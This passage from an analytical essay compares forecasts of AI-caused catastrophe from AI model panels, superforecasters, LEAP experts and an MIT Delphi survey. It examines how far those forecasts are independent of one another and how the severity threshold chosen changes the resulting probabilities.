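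The institute also tests how the forecasts depend on AI progress. Each model predicts the best score on the capabilities index in six months, then forecasts the risk again assuming faster or slower progress than expected. For a score at the 75th percentile of each model's own prediction, the forecast of AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take it from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

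#### The case for trusting them

The main argument for AIRO is that AI models have become good at ordinary forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions drawn from prediction platforms and from data series such as share prices. In July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms. AI models can also answer hundreds of questions every week, which no human panel could do.

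This evidence has gaps. The institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024 and statistically extrapolates their performance on later questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters in the comparison worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although research shows that teams do better. The objection is sound, though the company has a commercial interest in the matter.

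The systems that did best on ForecastBench also differ from AIRO's. Cassi AI's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for information on each, and combines the forecasts of several models. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind such specialised systems. That short lag matters much less than the fact that both kinds of system have a proven record only on questions that resolve soon, as the superforecasters did in 2022.

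Alexander also describes two weaknesses that affect AIRO in particular. The first is that AI models may be weak at conditional questions. About a year before his article, the institute found that they did much worse on these than on ordinary questions, and experts he spoke to thought the models were still behind the best superforecasters. These findings are a reason to treat the factor of 1.42 with caution. The second is that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In summer 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it went on to solve one.

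#### Whether the forecasts are independent

AI models are trained on text that includes published estimates of AI risk, and AIRO's models can find more online. Their median forecasts of 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100 are close to the 0.35%, 5% and 12% that AI experts gave in 2022. The similarity could be a coincidence or the result of similar reasoning, but the models' forecasts may also be based partly on the experts' figures.

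Something similar happened with prediction markets in an earlier test by the institute. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions. Copying a market price is a reasonable way to forecast an election, because traders lose money when they are wrong. There is less reason to copy published estimates of catastrophe by 2100, because the people who made them face no such penalty.

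Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gives the best evidence on how alike the models' answers are. He put one question to 241 models from 33 developers, without web access: how likely are future AI advances to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power? The wording came from a survey of AI researchers, whose answers provide a comparison:

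| | AI models | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 241 | 1,321 |
| Median | 10% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |

The question had no date and included loss of power as well as extinction, so the 10% isn't comparable with AIRO's forecasts of catastrophe. The narrow range of the models' answers matters more than the 10%. Researchers' answers varied five times as much, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk concludes that the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and probably reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by later training.

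If several forecasts share the same errors, combining them adds little. For *n* forecasts whose errors have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, averaging is worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent forecasts. With four models and a hypothetical correlation of 0.8, that is only 1.2. The four models at AIRO's launch came from just two companies, so a high correlation wouldn't be surprising.

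Kauk also found that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive. AIRO replaces its models as better ones appear, so its published risk estimate could rise even if the actual risk has not. Running the old and new models side by side for a few weeks would show how much of a rise came from the replacement.

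### Yearly risk in the 2026 forecasts

Like the 2022 forecasts, the 2026 forecasts imply a yearly risk that rises after 2030 and falls after 2050. The next table uses the same formula as before, but the first period is shorter for the newer forecasts, at about 4.6 years for LEAP and 4.3 years for AIRO.

| Forecast of AI catastrophe | Up to 2030 | 2031 to 2050 | 2051 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.0012% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
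| AI domain experts, 2022 | 0.043% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.066% | 0.086% | 0.062% |
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.017% | 0.046% | 0.020% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| AIRO models, 2026 | 0.11% | 0.29% | 0.14% |

The yearly risk implied by the LEAP experts' forecasts is about 60% lower than the 2022 experts' in both periods after 2030, but about 50% higher before 2031. The 2022 experts gave 0.35% for eight years. By June 2026, about 0.2% would have remained if they had spread that risk evenly, and the full 0.35% if they had expected all of it in the last few years of the decade. LEAP's 0.3% is between those figures, so it is consistent with no change of view about the 2020s.

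LEAP's shorter first period also helps explain why its forecast of yearly risk rises only 1.3-fold after 2030, compared with nearly sixfold for the 2022 experts. The 2022 forecasts covered several early years in which AI was too weak to cause a catastrophe, which lowered the average yearly risk before 2031. If the 2022 experts' entire 0.35% risk fell after May 2026, the yearly risk before 2031 would be 0.077%, and their rise would be only about threefold.

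In the rapid scenario, which assumes that sufficiently powerful AI will exist by 2030, the yearly risk doesn't rise after 2030. This supports the idea that forecasters gave low figures for the 2020s because they didn't expect such AI to exist yet.

The rapid scenario fits less well with the view that advanced AI is a one-time danger. Half of the 10% risk falls after 2050, at least 20 years after AI has matched the best humans. If the danger came only from the transition, most of it should have passed by then. The drop in yearly risk from 0.21% to 0.11% could instead come from uncertainty about how dangerous AI is, since two decades without a catastrophe would be evidence that it is less dangerous.

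AIRO includes a forecast for the next 12 months, which the human forecasts lack. It implies a yearly risk of 0.01% until September 2027 and about 0.14% from then through 2030. Most of the rise therefore comes well before 2031. After 2050, AIRO's yearly risk halves, a larger drop than in any of the 2022 forecasts. These figures also come from medians at separate dates, so the individual models may not all have forecast this pattern.

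### How the severity threshold changes the number

Participants in the LEAP survey also forecast the probability of a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. The experts' figure is 31 times their 2% forecast for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by the same date. The same panel answered both questions in the same survey, so the difference comes almost entirely from the size of the event.

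Superforecasters thought the smaller disaster more likely than experts did, whereas in 2022 they had thought catastrophe less likely than experts did. Their low figures in 2022 therefore don't necessarily mean that they considered AI harmless. Participants most often expected such a disaster to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. These could easily kill 50 people, but it is much harder to see how they would kill 800 million.

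Both groups estimated that if a smaller disaster happens, there is a 25% chance it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance it comes by 2035. This puts the experts' overall probability of a smaller disaster at about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. Anyone who expected a smaller disaster to serve as a warning and prompt new safeguards could consistently give it a high probability and give the larger disaster a low one.

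The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a study with much higher figures for "catastrophic" harm. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The panel included academics, policymakers, staff of AI safety institutes and risk managers from large companies, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

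Experts each rated the risks within their expertise from a list of 24 kinds of AI risk. For each risk, they divided their probability among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Assuming companies and governments took no further measures against AI risks, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of reaching that level by late 2030. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, it fell to 12%, and all 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance of reaching the top level.

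| Forecast | Threshold | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | To 2031 | About 16% |
| MIT Delphi experts, dangerous capabilities | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or similar harm | To late 2030 | 21.5% |
| AIRO models | 10% of the population dies | To 2030 | 0.47% |
| LEAP experts | More than 10% of the population dies | To 2030 | 0.3% |

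Saeri and colleagues attribute the gap between their figures and the tournament's to their lower threshold of a million deaths, about 1/800 of the number the tournament required. Their financial threshold of $100 billion is lower still. Experts in the LEAP survey expected internet crime losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. A few years of such losses in one country would exceed $100 billion, although AI would be responsible for only part of them.

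The surveys also differ greatly in the amount of financial damage that counts as equivalent to one death. Dividing each financial threshold by the matching number of deaths gives $100,000 per death in the MIT study, $2.2 million in one of AIRO's separate questions about smaller harms ($220 billion or 100,000 deaths), and $2 billion in LEAP's question. A purely financial disaster is therefore a relatively easy way to reach the top level in the MIT study, while a fatal accident is usually the easier way to meet LEAP's threshold.

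The threshold can't fully explain the difference between the forecasts. LEAP's probability is about 16%, lower than the MIT study's 21.5% for just one of its 24 risks, even though a disaster that met the MIT study's standard for deaths or financial losses in a single event would also meet LEAP's. The MIT study also counted damage to democracy and privacy, and harm that builds up over many events. It reported means, which a few high answers can raise, while LEAP reported medians.

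The five-level scale may also have raised the MIT figures. An expert with no idea how severe the harm would be might spread the probability evenly across the levels, which would put 20% on the top one. The averages of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks are close to that. The same expert might well have given a much smaller number if asked directly for the chance of a million deaths by 2030.

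Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance that at least one of the 18 risks would lead to catastrophe, and they warn readers not to infer a high probability from the separate figures. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but these risks overlap. A biological weapon designed with AI could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapons risk, and competition between developers could contribute to either.
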